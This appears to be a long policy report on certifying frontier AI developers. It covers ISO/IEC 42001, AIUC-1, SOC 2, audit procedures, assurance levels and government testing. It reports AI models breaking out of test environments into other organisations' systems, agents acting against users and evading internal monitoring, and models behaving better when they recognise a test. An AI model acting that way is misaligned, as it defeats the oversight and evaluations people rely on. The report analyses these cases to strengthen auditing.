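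A single model is the narrowest thing to certify, but it can be used in very different systems. The same model may answer questions on a shop's website, with no access to anything else, and also run an agent that holds a company's passwords. Tests of the model alone can reveal its tendencies but not what it will have access to, while tests of one system may not apply to the next. Developers also sometimes update a model without changing its name, so a certificate would have to identify the exact version.

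### Two ways for certification to fail

Cihon and colleagues distinguish two failures, using terms from management research. In "symbol-substance decoupling", practice does not match the certificate, as would happen if managers signed a year's worth of access lists the night before the assessor arrived. In "means-ends decoupling", the developer follows the practice, but it does not achieve its purpose. For example, a developer might keep every list faithfully while its models escaped through systems that were on the lists.

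These failures need different remedies. To prevent the first, assessors should return repeatedly and gather their own evidence instead of relying on the applicant's documents, which is how Energy Star came to approve imaginary products. Stricter auditing does not fix the second failure, because it only confirms more reliably that the developer meets a useless criterion.

The paper gives three reasons why criteria fail to achieve their purpose. They may be too uniform. For example, a rule that prescribes a particular dataset for its demographic diversity will hold developers back once a better dataset exists. They may be so narrow that they move the harm elsewhere, as when a performance requirement leads developers to use more computing power and therefore more energy. Or they may be so rigid that they prevent a better solution.

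The barrier criterion could move harm elsewhere. If a developer cuts a model off from every outside system during tests, the model cannot browse or install software as it might after release. The tests become safer, but the developer learns less about how the model uses those abilities.

There is some evidence that certification can avoid both failures. Cihon and colleagues cite studies of ISO 14001, an environmental management standard, which found that certified companies were more likely to have environmental practices in place and that companies with those practices performed better environmentally. Selection may explain part of this, since well-run companies may be more eager to seek certification. The same test would also be hard to run for AI, because it is harder to tell whether a developer's models have become less dangerous than whether a factory pollutes less.

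### ISO/IEC 42001

ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. It is a management-system standard, so it sets requirements for how an organisation runs its AI work, not a level of performance that its AI must reach. A hospital that buys a scheduling tool and a developer of a frontier model can both use the standard.

An organisation first decides which of its activities the management system will cover. Its senior managers adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities and provide staff and money. The organisation then assesses the risks of its AI and decides how to treat them. It must separately assess how its systems could affect individuals, groups and society.

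An annex lists 38 controls for areas such as data quality, testing, event logs, incident reporting and dealings with suppliers. The organisation compares its measures with this list and writes a "statement of applicability", which records the controls it needs and justifies leaving out the others. Once the system is running, the organisation has to monitor it, conduct internal audits, review the results with senior management and correct any faults.

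The standard leaves the most important decisions to each organisation, which sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, chooses its tests and decides what score is good enough. A developer that applied the standard to the Accord's clause on hacking would probably produce something like the access list and the incident log, but it would still decide for itself how hard to test its barriers and how many break-ins to tolerate. One developer might accept a break-in rate of one in 100 and another a rate of one in 100,000, and both could earn the certificate if they followed their own procedures.

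This freedom lets the standard suit very different organisations, since no single threshold would make sense for both the hospital and the developer. But it also means that a certificate is evidence of orderly management, and only indirect evidence that a model is safe.

Companies began obtaining certificates about a year after the standard appeared. The American accreditation body ANAB first accredited a certification body for ISO/IEC 42001 in September 2024, according to Sensiba, an audit firm that ANAB later accredited. Amazon Web Services announced its certificate that November. It covered Bedrock, which gives customers access to AI models; the workplace assistant Q Business; and Textract and Transcribe, which extract text from documents and speech. Google's certificate covers Google Cloud services. Microsoft obtained one for Microsoft 365 Copilot in early 2025 and later added Security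 Copilot and the models it offers through Azure AI Foundry.

These scopes are broad, but none covers the whole company. A customer cannot infer from the AWS certificate that Amazon manages the AI in its warehouses equally well, or how another developer trained a model offered through Bedrock.

Anthropic announced an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in January 2025 and later disclosed the four cases in which Claude models had entered other organisations' systems. The standard requires a company to manage such risks and to correct faults when it finds them, but it does not require that models never leave a test environment. The certificate was therefore not a promise about Claude's behaviour, and the four cases do not show that the auditor was careless or that the management system was a sham.

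### AIUC-1 and technical tests

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) wrote AIUC-1, a newer standard for AI agents that includes technical tests. arc42's *AIUC-1*, an entry on a website about software quality, notes that the standard is one small company's commercial initiative. An ISO standard, by contrast, needs the votes of national standards bodies.

Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026) explains how AIUC-1 complements ISO/IEC 42001. Schellman is an audit firm that sells assessments against AIUC-1. ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation governs all its AI, while AIUC-1 covers whether it runs a particular agent responsibly. AIUC-1 has six parts: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and society. The society part includes safeguards against cyberattacks and threats to national security, which the agent's customers might not ask about.

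Some of its requirements come close to the worked criteria. One concerns tool calls, the instructions that an agent sends to other software, such as a database or a payment service. Outside experts must test at least every three months whether these calls carry out unauthorised actions, reach restricted information or go beyond the agent's remit. *Third-party testing of tool calls*, on myctrl.tools, reproduces the requirement and lists it as mandatory. The requirement specifies who does the testing and how often, but sets no maximum failure rate. Unless AIUC sets one elsewhere, two agents could meet the requirement with quite different test results.

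Software can supply some of the other evidence. Aguardic, a company that sells controls for AI agents, says its product generates evidence that includes logs of an agent's actions and records of blocked tool calls. The customer still has to write the list of permitted actions, and the company concedes that its automated tests do not replace having an outside team attack the agent. An assessor might therefore check an access list or a barrier cheaply and often, but behaviour tests would still be expensive.

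Schellman says the AIUC-1 process takes four to eight weeks for most organisations. AIUC staff first look for gaps in the applicant's safeguards and help close them. They then test the agent for faults such as leaking data, making unsafe tool calls and obeying malicious instructions hidden in text it reads. Finally, an auditor examines the evidence and decides whether the agent conforms. *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*, from the British standards organisation BSI, describes a similar division of labour, in which BSI audits the applicant's policies and operational controls.

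AIUC wrote the standard, helps applicants meet it, and then runs the tests that set it apart from ISO/IEC 42001. Desai (2026), Schellman's own chief executive, gives a reason for caution in *Schellman CEO*, although she was discussing the Accord. She argues that an evaluator's objectivity "deserves scrutiny" if the evaluator helped design the controls it is judging. A separate auditor at the end reduces the problem, but the auditor still relies on AIUC's test results.

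Certified companies may also overstate the result. Fieldguide (2026), which makes AI software for accountants, announced that its certificate "validates that Fieldguide's AI agents operate safely" in demanding work. It would have been more accurate to say that the agents had the required safeguards and passed certain tests on certain dates. Quarterly retesting keeps those dates recent, but a developer that updates its agent every two weeks will release about six versions between tests.

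In October 2026, AIUC and the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) announced that they would combine AIUC-1 certification with SOC 2 examinations. In a SOC 2 examination, a licensed accountant reports on a company's controls over its information systems, using the AICPA's Trust Services Criteria. According to the Journal of Accountancy, the joint offering is a pilot that should launch fully in early 2027.

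Combining SOC 2 with AIUC-1 makes sense because the two examinations cover different layers. If one agent serves two competing law firms, a SOC 2 examination could establish that the firms' files are in separate databases, but not whether the agent might repeat something from one firm's files in an answer to the other. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, identifies this as a gap in SOC 2 that AIUC-1 is meant to close.

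The offering has a narrower purpose than the Accord. The partners present it as a review of the business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). AIUC-1 also examines deployed agents, whereas Anthropic's four cases began in test environments. A developer could hold the ISO certificate, the AIUC-1 certificate and a clean SOC 2 report and still have no outside confirmation that its unreleased models stay within their test environments.

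### Fixed criteria and outcome criteria

ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1 represent two sides of a dispute about how specific criteria should be. A fixed criterion prescribes a measure, such as a test every three months or a test machine with no route to the internet. An outcome criterion specifies a result, such as models under test never reaching a system without its owner's permission, and lets the developer choose how to achieve it.

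Fixed criteria are easier to compare and enforce. A machine either has a route to the internet or does not, so six assessors who visited the Accord's six signatories would probably agree about what they found. But a fixed criterion can become outdated. If someone built a filter that let models use the internet safely during tests, a developer that adopted it would fail the criterion, even if its tests were safe and more realistic than anyone else's.

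An outcome criterion would allow the filter, but the assessor would have to decide whether it was good enough. Two assessors could reasonably disagree, and a developer that can choose its own assessor has an incentive to pick the more lenient one. Outcome criteria therefore depend much more on the competence and independence of assessors.

Cihon and colleagues favour emphasising matters that change slowly, such as the values and training of the people who build AI, and revising technical criteria as the technology develops. They argue that developers who have absorbed the purpose of a rule will act well in situations that its writers did not foresee. However, an assessor can count the hours of ethics training that engineers attended but can hardly measure whether it changed their decisions, so a criterion meant to last could easily end up measuring only attendance.

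AIUC instead accepts that its criteria will become outdated. Sensiba, which audits against AIUC-1, says the standard changes every quarter to reflect new research, capabilities and incidents. This keeps the tests relevant but makes certifications harder to compare over time, because an agent certified in January and one certified in October may have met different requirements.

The SOC 2 criteria are closer to outcomes and have lasted longer. The present set dates from 2017, and the AICPA revised the accompanying guidance in 2022. It has now proposed changes to the criteria themselves (Umesh, 2026, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*) and will take comments until 15 January 2027 (CPA Practice Advisor, 2026, *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*). The joint offering may therefore combine a part that changes every few months with SOC 2 criteria that change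 once or twice a decade.

A compromise is to make the outcome binding and use a fixed test as the standard way to show compliance. The outcome could remain in force for years, while the test would expire on a set date. A developer could use another method if it proved that the method worked at least as well as the test, and the certification body would publish its reasons for agreeing. Harmonised standards play a similar role under the EU's AI Act. Their delay shows the main risk of this design, that the tests may not be ready when the duties that depend on them take effect.

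## How an assessor would gather evidence and decide

A company that wants an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate goes through a two-stage audit. In stage one, an auditor reads the company's documents and judges whether its management system is ready for examination. In stage two, usually weeks later, the audit team checks whether staff do what the documents describe. The procedure comes from ISO/IEC 17021-1, a standard for bodies that certify management systems of every kind, including environmental ones.

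A frontier developer could go through the same assessment steps, but the assessor would have to test its models as well as its procedures. Most of the evidence would be secret, and much of it would be out of date within months.

### Scope and documents

Suppose a developer applies for a certificate against the four criteria worked out for the Accord's clause on hacking: the access list, the barrier, the behaviour test and the incident log. The developer and the certification body first agree on the scope, meaning the models, teams and activities the certificate will cover. In an ISO audit, the scope also helps determine how many days the auditors spend.

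A developer can greatly influence the result at this point without breaking any rule. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "abstraction error" for an audit that is right about the part it examined but wrong about the company. A developer runs many models at once, including research versions, versions for particular customers and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. An auditor could correctly find that the best-known model is well controlled while the company also runs a riskier one. For the hacking criteria, the scope would have to include unreleased models, because Anthropic's incidents began in test environments.

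Brundage and colleagues want auditors to consider the company as a whole and to be free to widen the scope during the audit. That costs more and makes the price hard to fix in advance.

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) sorts a reviewer's sources into four kinds. Structural sources, such as organisation charts, describe how a company intends to govern itself. Procedural sources, such as internal reports, describe how it carries out those intentions. Operational sources, mainly interviews, show whether staff follow the procedures. Technical sources include the code and the monitoring systems.

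Stage one relies mostly on structural and procedural sources. The auditor might learn that the developer has no rule on who may approve an access list, or that one team keeps its lists in a separate system. ISO auditors report such gaps before stage two so the company has time to fix them. A developer with good written policies can pass stage one fairly easily, regardless of what happens in its test environments.

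### Interviews, records and tests

In stage two, the auditors watch people work. For the access list, an auditor could ask an engineer to start a test run and see whether the software requires an approved list first. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than an auditor with none. He thinks auditors need "access to people, primarily".

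Homewood and colleagues cite research suggesting that employees may tell a reviewer about problems they have kept from senior managers, but also warn that some employees will censor themselves. An auditor can reduce this by meeting engineers without their managers and asking several of them the same question.

The auditors also sample records. They should choose the sample themselves from a complete list, because even a very large sample will miss any runs the developer left out of its log. Brundage and colleagues suggest "compute accounting", which tracks how a company uses its computing power. If the accounts show a thousand processors busy for a weekend and the log has no matching run, the log is incomplete. Compute accounting is still technically difficult, so auditors doing less intensive work would have to accept the company's figures without checking them.

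The audit differs most from the ISO pattern in testing the model, which ISO/IEC 42001 does not require auditors to do. Brundage and colleagues describe several precautions. The auditors write down their questions and pass rules before they see any results. They rerun a sample of the developer's own tests to check whether it reported them fairly, then run private tests that the developer has never seen. They can also hide distinctive strings of text in the test material to help them detect later whether someone trained a model on it. They compare the statistical pattern of the model's outputs with that of the model customers use, in case the developer has supplied a different version.

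### Grading and correcting faults

ISO auditors call a failure to meet a requirement a nonconformity. It is major if it casts doubt on whether the management system can achieve its intended results, and minor if it is an isolated lapse. For example, auditors might check 50 test runs and find one without an access list. The nonconformity is probably minor if an engineer forgot the list during a network failure, but major if the team responsible for the run has never heard of the rule.

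The company must then repair the damage and find the cause of each fault. The certification body can accept a plan for correcting a minor fault, but it must verify the correction of a major one before it certifies the company. If it can't do so within six months of the end of stage two, it must repeat that stage.

Faults in a model are harder to correct than missing paperwork. If a model enters a forbidden system in three of 300 trials, the developer can retrain it, but a model retrained on those three trials may learn to pass them and still fail others like them. The assessor would therefore need to run new trials and repeat any other test whose result the retraining could have changed.

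### Decision and publication

Under ISO rules, someone who took no part in the audit decides whether to certify. Brundage and colleagues would let the developer correct factual errors in the draft findings and record its objections. If a developer refuses access without adequate justification, they want the auditor to count the refusal against the developer, as financial auditors do when a client withholds its accounts.

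The public usually learns little from an ISO certificate beyond the organisation's name, the standard, the scope and the dates. The audit report stays confidential, so a customer can't tell whether the company passed easily or barely. Brundage and colleagues recommend publishing at least a redacted report that states the scope, the conclusions, the reasoning and any reservations.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving developers a narrow right to redact sensitive information. The evaluator would keep editorial control and state whether the redactions matter to the conclusions. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, doubts that the right would stay narrow. She told Krywko that redactions would be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one".

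Charnock and colleagues also mention exit clauses, which would let a developer withdraw before the evaluator publishes anything. Such a clause might persuade a nervous company to take part, but it would also distort the public record, because companies with bad results would be the most likely to withdraw. A certification body could limit the damage by publishing the name of every applicant, including those that withdrew.

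### Surveillance, renewal and withdrawal

An ISO management-system certificate normally lasts three years. The certification body carries out a surveillance audit at least once in each calendar year between full audits, with the first within 12 months of the decision to certify. Surveillance audits are shorter than the original audit and cover only part of the system, but they should always look at complaints and at the faults found last time. Before the certificate expires, the body conducts a renewal audit of the whole system.

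If a company develops a serious fault or refuses a visit, the certification body suspends its certificate, usually for no more than six months. If the company has not solved the problem by then, the body withdraws the certificate or narrows its scope. For example, a developer whose access lists are in order but whose barriers no longer work might stay certified only for its record-keeping.

Annual visits are too infrequent for frontier AI. If a fault appears at a random time between two visits a year apart, it lasts six months on average before an auditor can find it. Quarterly visits reduce the average to about six weeks, but a developer's AI agents could still do a great deal of work in that time.

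### What each level of access can confirm

How much an assessor can establish depends on what the developer lets it see.

| Access | What an assessor can confirm | What it cannot confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Public documents | The developer has made a promise, and its published statements agree with one another | Whether anyone inside the company keeps the promise |
| Ordinary model access | The model does something dangerous when asked in a particular way | That it never would, or how the company runs its tests |
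| Internal documents and staff | Managers approved the runs in the sample, and engineers know the rules | What the records omit, or how a model will behave |
| Unreleased models and live systems | Barriers and alarms work when the assessor tries to defeat them | Whether an untried route would succeed, or what the developer has kept hidden |

An assessor can use public documents to test a developer's reasoning as well as to check for consistency. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes a review of a public safety case, which is a structured argument that a system's risk is acceptable. Google DeepMind had argued that its models were incapable of scheming, or secretly pursuing aims of their own. The reviewers used an established method called Assurance 2.0 to test whether the argument was coherent. A reviewer working this way can find a missing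 step in the reasoning, but has to accept the developer's account of its experiments.

Ordinary access, which researchers call black-box access, means sending questions to a model and reading its answers. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) explains that with this access, safety filters can hide what the underlying model is able to do, and query limits can leave the evaluator with too few results for a reliable estimate.

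Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's internal workings. The evaluator may see the probabilities that the model assigns to possible next words, and may be able to train the model further. A black-box tester can rule out a rare behaviour only after a huge number of trials in which it never appears. With next-word probabilities, an evaluator can sometimes estimate how likely the behaviour is from far fewer trials. Such estimates are easier to make for a single answer than for an agent that takes hundreds of steps. White-box access lets the evaluator inspect all of the model's internal calculations.

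None of these three kinds of access shows an assessor how the company supervises its models. In March 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, placed one of its staff at Anthropic for three weeks to attack part of the system that monitors the company's internal AI agents. According to Charnock and colleagues, this was the first "embedded assessment" of a frontier developer, in which outsiders get roughly the access an employee has. The evaluator found that changing one software setting made the system misclassify agents' activity, so that monitoring was much less likely to cover it. METR described the flaw as "highly non-obvious" to anyone who did not know Anthropic's infrastructure. The finding is good evidence that document review and ordinary model access would have missed this flaw, but one evaluator's three weeks on part of one system can't show how many others remain.

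Deeper access also exposes more secrets. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that counted 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. The usual precautions come from other industries. European Central Bank inspectors, for example, work inside the bank they are examining, in lockable offices and with read-only access to its systems. Charnock and colleagues argue that assessors working on the developer's premises can see more at less risk, because the developer does not have to send sensitive material over the internet.

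### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues combine access, time and confidence into four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs. An auditor mostly looks for mistakes at the lower levels, but at the higher levels it also has to consider that the company may be lying.

| Level | Time | Access | Confidence | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off; written statements from the company | No glaring problem in the system examined | Practice may differ from the documents, and concealment would probably succeed |
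| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access; samples of logs; safety documents, decision records and staff interviews | The company acted as it claimed in the areas sampled | Areas outside the sample, hidden training runs, sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; authority to examine any system or decision; continuous monitoring | The conclusion is highly likely to be true, and most concealment would come to light | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself, or tampered hardware |
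| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, checks on the hardware, several independent teams and unannounced inspections | The conclusion holds even if a well-funded company is trying to cheat | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of |

Brundage and colleagues estimate, with what they call very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit could cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. The two highest levels could cost several million dollars a year. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 they considered AAL-1 achievable and expected AAL-2 to be achievable by mid-2026. They thought AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if serious investment began soon.

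The levels are ranks with no probabilities attached. Nobody has yet measured how often an AAL-2 audit catches a fault that an AAL-1 audit would miss, so a customer couldn't use either level in the formula for the value of a declaration. Some of the proposal's many authors also work for organisations that might supply the audits, including METR and AIUC. Still, the scale would stop a developer from using the word "audited" for both three weeks of black-box testing and a year of open inspection.

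An ISO/IEC 42001 audit is hard to place on this scale. Its auditors interview staff and sample records, as at AAL-2, but may learn less about the models than an AAL-1 auditor would.

### Reviews of safety frameworks

Many frontier developers have written their own guidelines, known as safety frameworks, which set out how the company will recognise and control catastrophic risks, such as a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. Homewood and colleagues counted 12 companies with published frameworks in May 2025. Anthropic and G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, had promised to let outsiders review whether they followed their own frameworks.

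Homewood and colleagues distinguish a compliance review, which assesses whether a company follows its framework, from an adequacy review, which assesses whether the framework and its implementation are good enough. They describe three ways to review compliance. The reviewer can work directly from the framework's text, turn it into a list of specific controls and check each one, or rate how well developed each of the company's processes is.

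They also sketch reviews that vary in ambition. In the cheapest, a large accounting firm reads documents about the company's structure and works from the framework as written, and the company announces only that a review took place. In the most thorough, accountants and technical experts use all four kinds of source and check a full list of controls every year. The company publishes a summary and delays certain actions, possibly including a model release, until it complies in the most important areas. The public would learn almost nothing from the cheapest version, since a company that failed could make the same announcement as one that passed.

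Homewood and colleagues wrote before anyone had tried much of this. The pilots of 2026 mostly examined adequacy. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR more non-public information and more editorial independence than in earlier evaluations. METR concluded that the companies' internal AI agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to begin small "rogue deployments", in which agents operate outside the company's control, but could not have made them highly robust. The report also documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

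METR returned to Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to study how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR used the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, who interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR estimated that the company's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate, but would not have been surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

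During the same visit, METR checked part of Anthropic's own risk assessment. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low. It also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A certification body would have had to decide on a pass or a fail, which would have been difficult even with months of access. This suggests that the threshold needed a more precise definition before anyone could certify compliance with it.

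Readers can't check much of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic did not stop METR from publishing its main conclusions about risk but, as METR disclosed, it redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. METR listed the kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can at least see where they are relying on its judgement.

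OpenAI took a similar step on 16 November 2026, when it signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR. It presented the agreements as part of its commitments under the Accord. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the terms fell short of the employee-level access that chief executive Sam Altman had pledged in September.

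### What METR's OpenAI inquiry cost

The best public figure for the cost of such work comes from an investigation by METR. In July 2026, during an internal test, OpenAI's models broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI invited METR to examine how the models had behaved.

METR had already said that investigators in a proper inquiry should be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for earlier signs of the behaviour. The Decoder reports that METR expected a full inquiry to take weeks or months.

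The actual inquiry was much smaller. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI for six days in total and published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They concentrated on one week in July. According to beSpacific's copy of the report's opening, they left out earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the company's investigation and planned repairs. METR took no payment.

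The investigators could not query the main model involved or directly access data from the relevant infrastructure. They asked OpenAI how it had put together the transcripts it gave them, and requested a fuller set because the first had gaps. There was far too much material for three people to read, so they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which Charnock and colleagues describe as often unreliable.

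This analysis used about $400,000 in API credits, which customers buy to use a model through software. The California State Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI* notes that OpenAI supplied the credits free, and that the investigators used a model from the same family as one involved in the incident. Such a model might be too lenient when assessing related models. Using another company's model would reduce this risk, but OpenAI would then have to give a competitor's system access to its transcripts.

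The credits alone, at a retail price of $400,000, cost about as much as Brundage and colleagues expected a whole AAL-1 audit to cost, including salaries. The comparison is rough, because OpenAI presumably spent less than that to provide the service, and investigating a serious incident takes more reading than sampling routine records. But the reading grows with the number of agents a developer runs, and an assessor without a large budget would depend on the developer for the means to do it. Under the Accord, the company could decide how much of this help its auditor receives.

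### When the model changes

A developer can make a certificate misleading without releasing a new model, by giving the existing one a new tool, relaxing a safety filter or changing its instructions. A three-year ISO cycle is too slow for changes this frequent.

Brundage and colleagues propose "live certification". Each certificate would list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and how customers access the model. If one of these changed materially, the certification body would flag or downgrade the certificate until it had reviewed the change. Auditors would review slow-moving matters such as governance once or twice a year, review new models when they appear, and use automatic monitoring to check software settings continuously.

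Under the four hacking criteria, a new model would immediately invalidate the behaviour test but would not affect the incident log. The assessor would need to repeat the barrier test if the new model had new tools.

A material change is hard to define. If every adjustment counted, the certificate would hardly ever be valid, but a developer allowed to decide for itself would have a reason to call most changes minor. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that AI has no agreed threshold comparable to those in financial auditing.

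Charnock and colleagues propose keeping evaluators inside the company continuously and having them publish a detailed report at least every quarter. The evaluators could then notice changes that the developer did not think worth reporting. Chiodo and Edwards object that people who share an office and go for drinks together become reluctant to criticise one another. Edwards called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Rotating the evaluators would help, but each new team would have to learn the company's systems.

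### When the model behaves differently under test

An assessor also has to consider that a model may behave better during a test than in ordinary use. In August 2026 researchers at Transluce, a non-profit AI laboratory, gave models the same tasks while changing who the user appeared to be. Krywko reports that the average effect was small, but that models gave more cautious answers, with longer and more critical reasoning, when the user appeared to work for an AI laboratory. Older models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they had recognised the user, but newer ones no longer do, which makes the change in behaviour harder to detect.

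The experiment varied the user and did not directly compare tests with real work. Even so, a test can mislead if the model sometimes recognises it. Suppose a model enters a forbidden system in 2% of opportunities when it believes the situation is real, and never when it recognises a test. If it never recognised a test, it would have only a 0.2% chance of completing 300 trials without entering the system. If it recognised nine tests in ten, that chance would rise to about 55%. After 300 trials without an entry, the usual calculation would let the assessor rule out a rate above 1%, although the real rate was 2%.

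Chiodo proposes sampling the model's behaviour when it does not detect that it is being observed. An assessor could do this with records of real use, subject to customers' privacy. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that random samples would not help anyone anticipate a problem. An assessor therefore needs both records of real use and deliberate tests. With grey-box access, an assessor can also look inside the model for signs that it is holding back.

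The barrier criterion offers some protection because it does not depend on the model behaving well. If a test machine has no internet connection, even a model that behaves well only when watched cannot get out through the internet. A certification body that distrusted its behaviour tests could give more weight to such controls. This would work better for models under test than for released agents, which need access to other systems to be useful.

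### Risks that nobody thought to test

The assessor can test only for problems that someone has imagined. A model that passes every trial on a mock network might still persuade an employee to give it a password, and the assessor would not detect this by applying any of the four criteria.

Open-ended searching is the most direct response. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to reserve some time for unscripted red-teaming and to be able to follow unexpected findings beyond the original scope. Auditors who work for several developers can also check each one for faults they have seen at the others, as far as their confidentiality agreements allow. These methods may still miss new kinds of faults.

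Certificates should therefore be narrowly worded. Brundage and colleagues give an example of a suitable conclusion for an AAL-1 audit: in three weeks of testing through ordinary access, the auditors found no evidence that the system could reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. A reader can see from this how long the auditors tested the system, what access they had and which risk they considered.

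Narrow wording is honest but less useful to customers. A hospital may not know whether three weeks is a long time, and the developer may shorten the sentence to "independently audited" in its advertisements. A certification body could require the developer to quote the conclusion in full and withdraw the certificate if the developer refused.

### Confidential testing by the US government

The United States already has a system of outside testing that works very differently from certification. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, under which developers may choose to let the government examine their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The White House described the order as a way to protect critical infrastructure and improve the government's own cyber defences. It added that it was "NOT conducting oversight of all new models", according to Newsday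 (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the order.

The government uses classified benchmarks to test how well models can carry out cyber operations. A model that reaches a classified threshold becomes a "covered frontier model", and the government then asks its developer for early access. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres, which do not depend on developers for money, act as independent assessors. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, feared that so much discretion would let the government use the process against companies it was in dispute with.

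Certification requires published criteria and a published result, and this process has neither. The August framework that implements the order is confidential. On 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 27 other organisations asked Trump to release it. They accepted that parts might have to stay secret but wanted the standards, requirements and structure made public. They also argued that sharing it only with the largest companies put smaller developers at a disadvantage.

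Some secrecy is reasonable. Publishing the attacks the government tests for could help an attacker, and a developer might train its model to pass those tests. Government testers can also use classified information about real threats that a private assessor would never see. The arrangement may work better than a public certificate for finding out whether a model is dangerous before its release.

It offers much less to anyone outside the government. A developer could truthfully tell a bank that federal experts had examined its model, but the bank would not know what they tested, what they found or whether the developer changed anything as a result. A 30-day examination of what a model can do reveals little about whether the company approves its access lists or keeps an honest incident log.

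## Who may certify, and who checks the certifiers

Under the Accord, a company could hire an external auditor that has never examined an AI model. Avani Desai, chief executive of the audit firm Schellman, points out that the text does not define who qualifies as an assessor, what independence requires or how assessors should handle conflicts of interest. Desai argues that two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour.

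She wants the signatories to set minimum qualifications. Assessors would disclose their commercial ties to the developer before starting work, explain their methods, and submit to an independent quality review. She also thinks the work needs two kinds of expert, because neither is qualified to assess everything. Technical evaluators understand how models behave and how attackers exploit them, and assurance professionals know how to examine controls and evidence.

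Schellman sells such assessments and would gain from rules that kept out untrained competitors. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), written by another auditor who would also gain, calls for rules for the Accord, partly to stop careless firms from undercutting careful ones. They still have a point, because if customers cannot tell a two-week audit from a two-month one, and both satisfy the Accord, the two-week firm will win most of the business.

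### The accreditation ladder

Certification to ISO/IEC 42001, the management-system standard for AI, already has a system for deciding who is competent to issue certificates. It involves four kinds of organisation:

1. The standard-setters, ISO and the IEC, write the requirements. They do not inspect companies or issue certificates.
2. An accreditation body, such as the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS) or America's ANAB, examines the firms that want to certify others.
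3. A certification body audits developers and decides which of them meet the standard.
4. The developer applies for the certificate, chooses the certification body and pays it.

For Anthropic's certificate, for example, the accreditation body was ANAB and the certification body was Schellman.

Certification bodies must also meet standards. The general rules in ISO/IEC 17021-1 are not enough for AI, because an auditor experienced in auditing factory waste may know how to sample records but not what a training run is. In 2025, ISO and the IEC therefore published ISO/IEC 42006, which the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) describes as requirements for bodies that audit and certify AI management systems. It adds rules including what auditors must know about AI and how much time they should allow for an audit.

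An accreditation body checks a certification body by reading its procedures and files, assessing its staff's competence, and watching its auditors at work. It repeats these checks and can suspend the accreditation. Accreditation bodies in different countries also evaluate one another.

This system took some time to reach AI. UKAS developed its scheme for ISO/IEC 42001 as part of what it called a global project. In January 2026, more than a year after ANAB's first accreditation for the standard, UKAS accredited the British Standards Institution (BSI), the first certification body to qualify under the scheme. Until then, a British company that wanted an accredited certificate needed one backed by a foreign accreditation body. Accreditation is usually voluntary, and companies can also buy certificates from unaccredited firms, so a customer has to look for the accreditation body's mark.

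The ladder closes part of the gap that Desai describes. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, a certification body may not sell advice on management systems, and people who have advised a company may not audit it for two years afterward. But the company still chooses and pays its certification body. The standard classifies this income as a potential threat to impartiality and requires the body to manage the risk.

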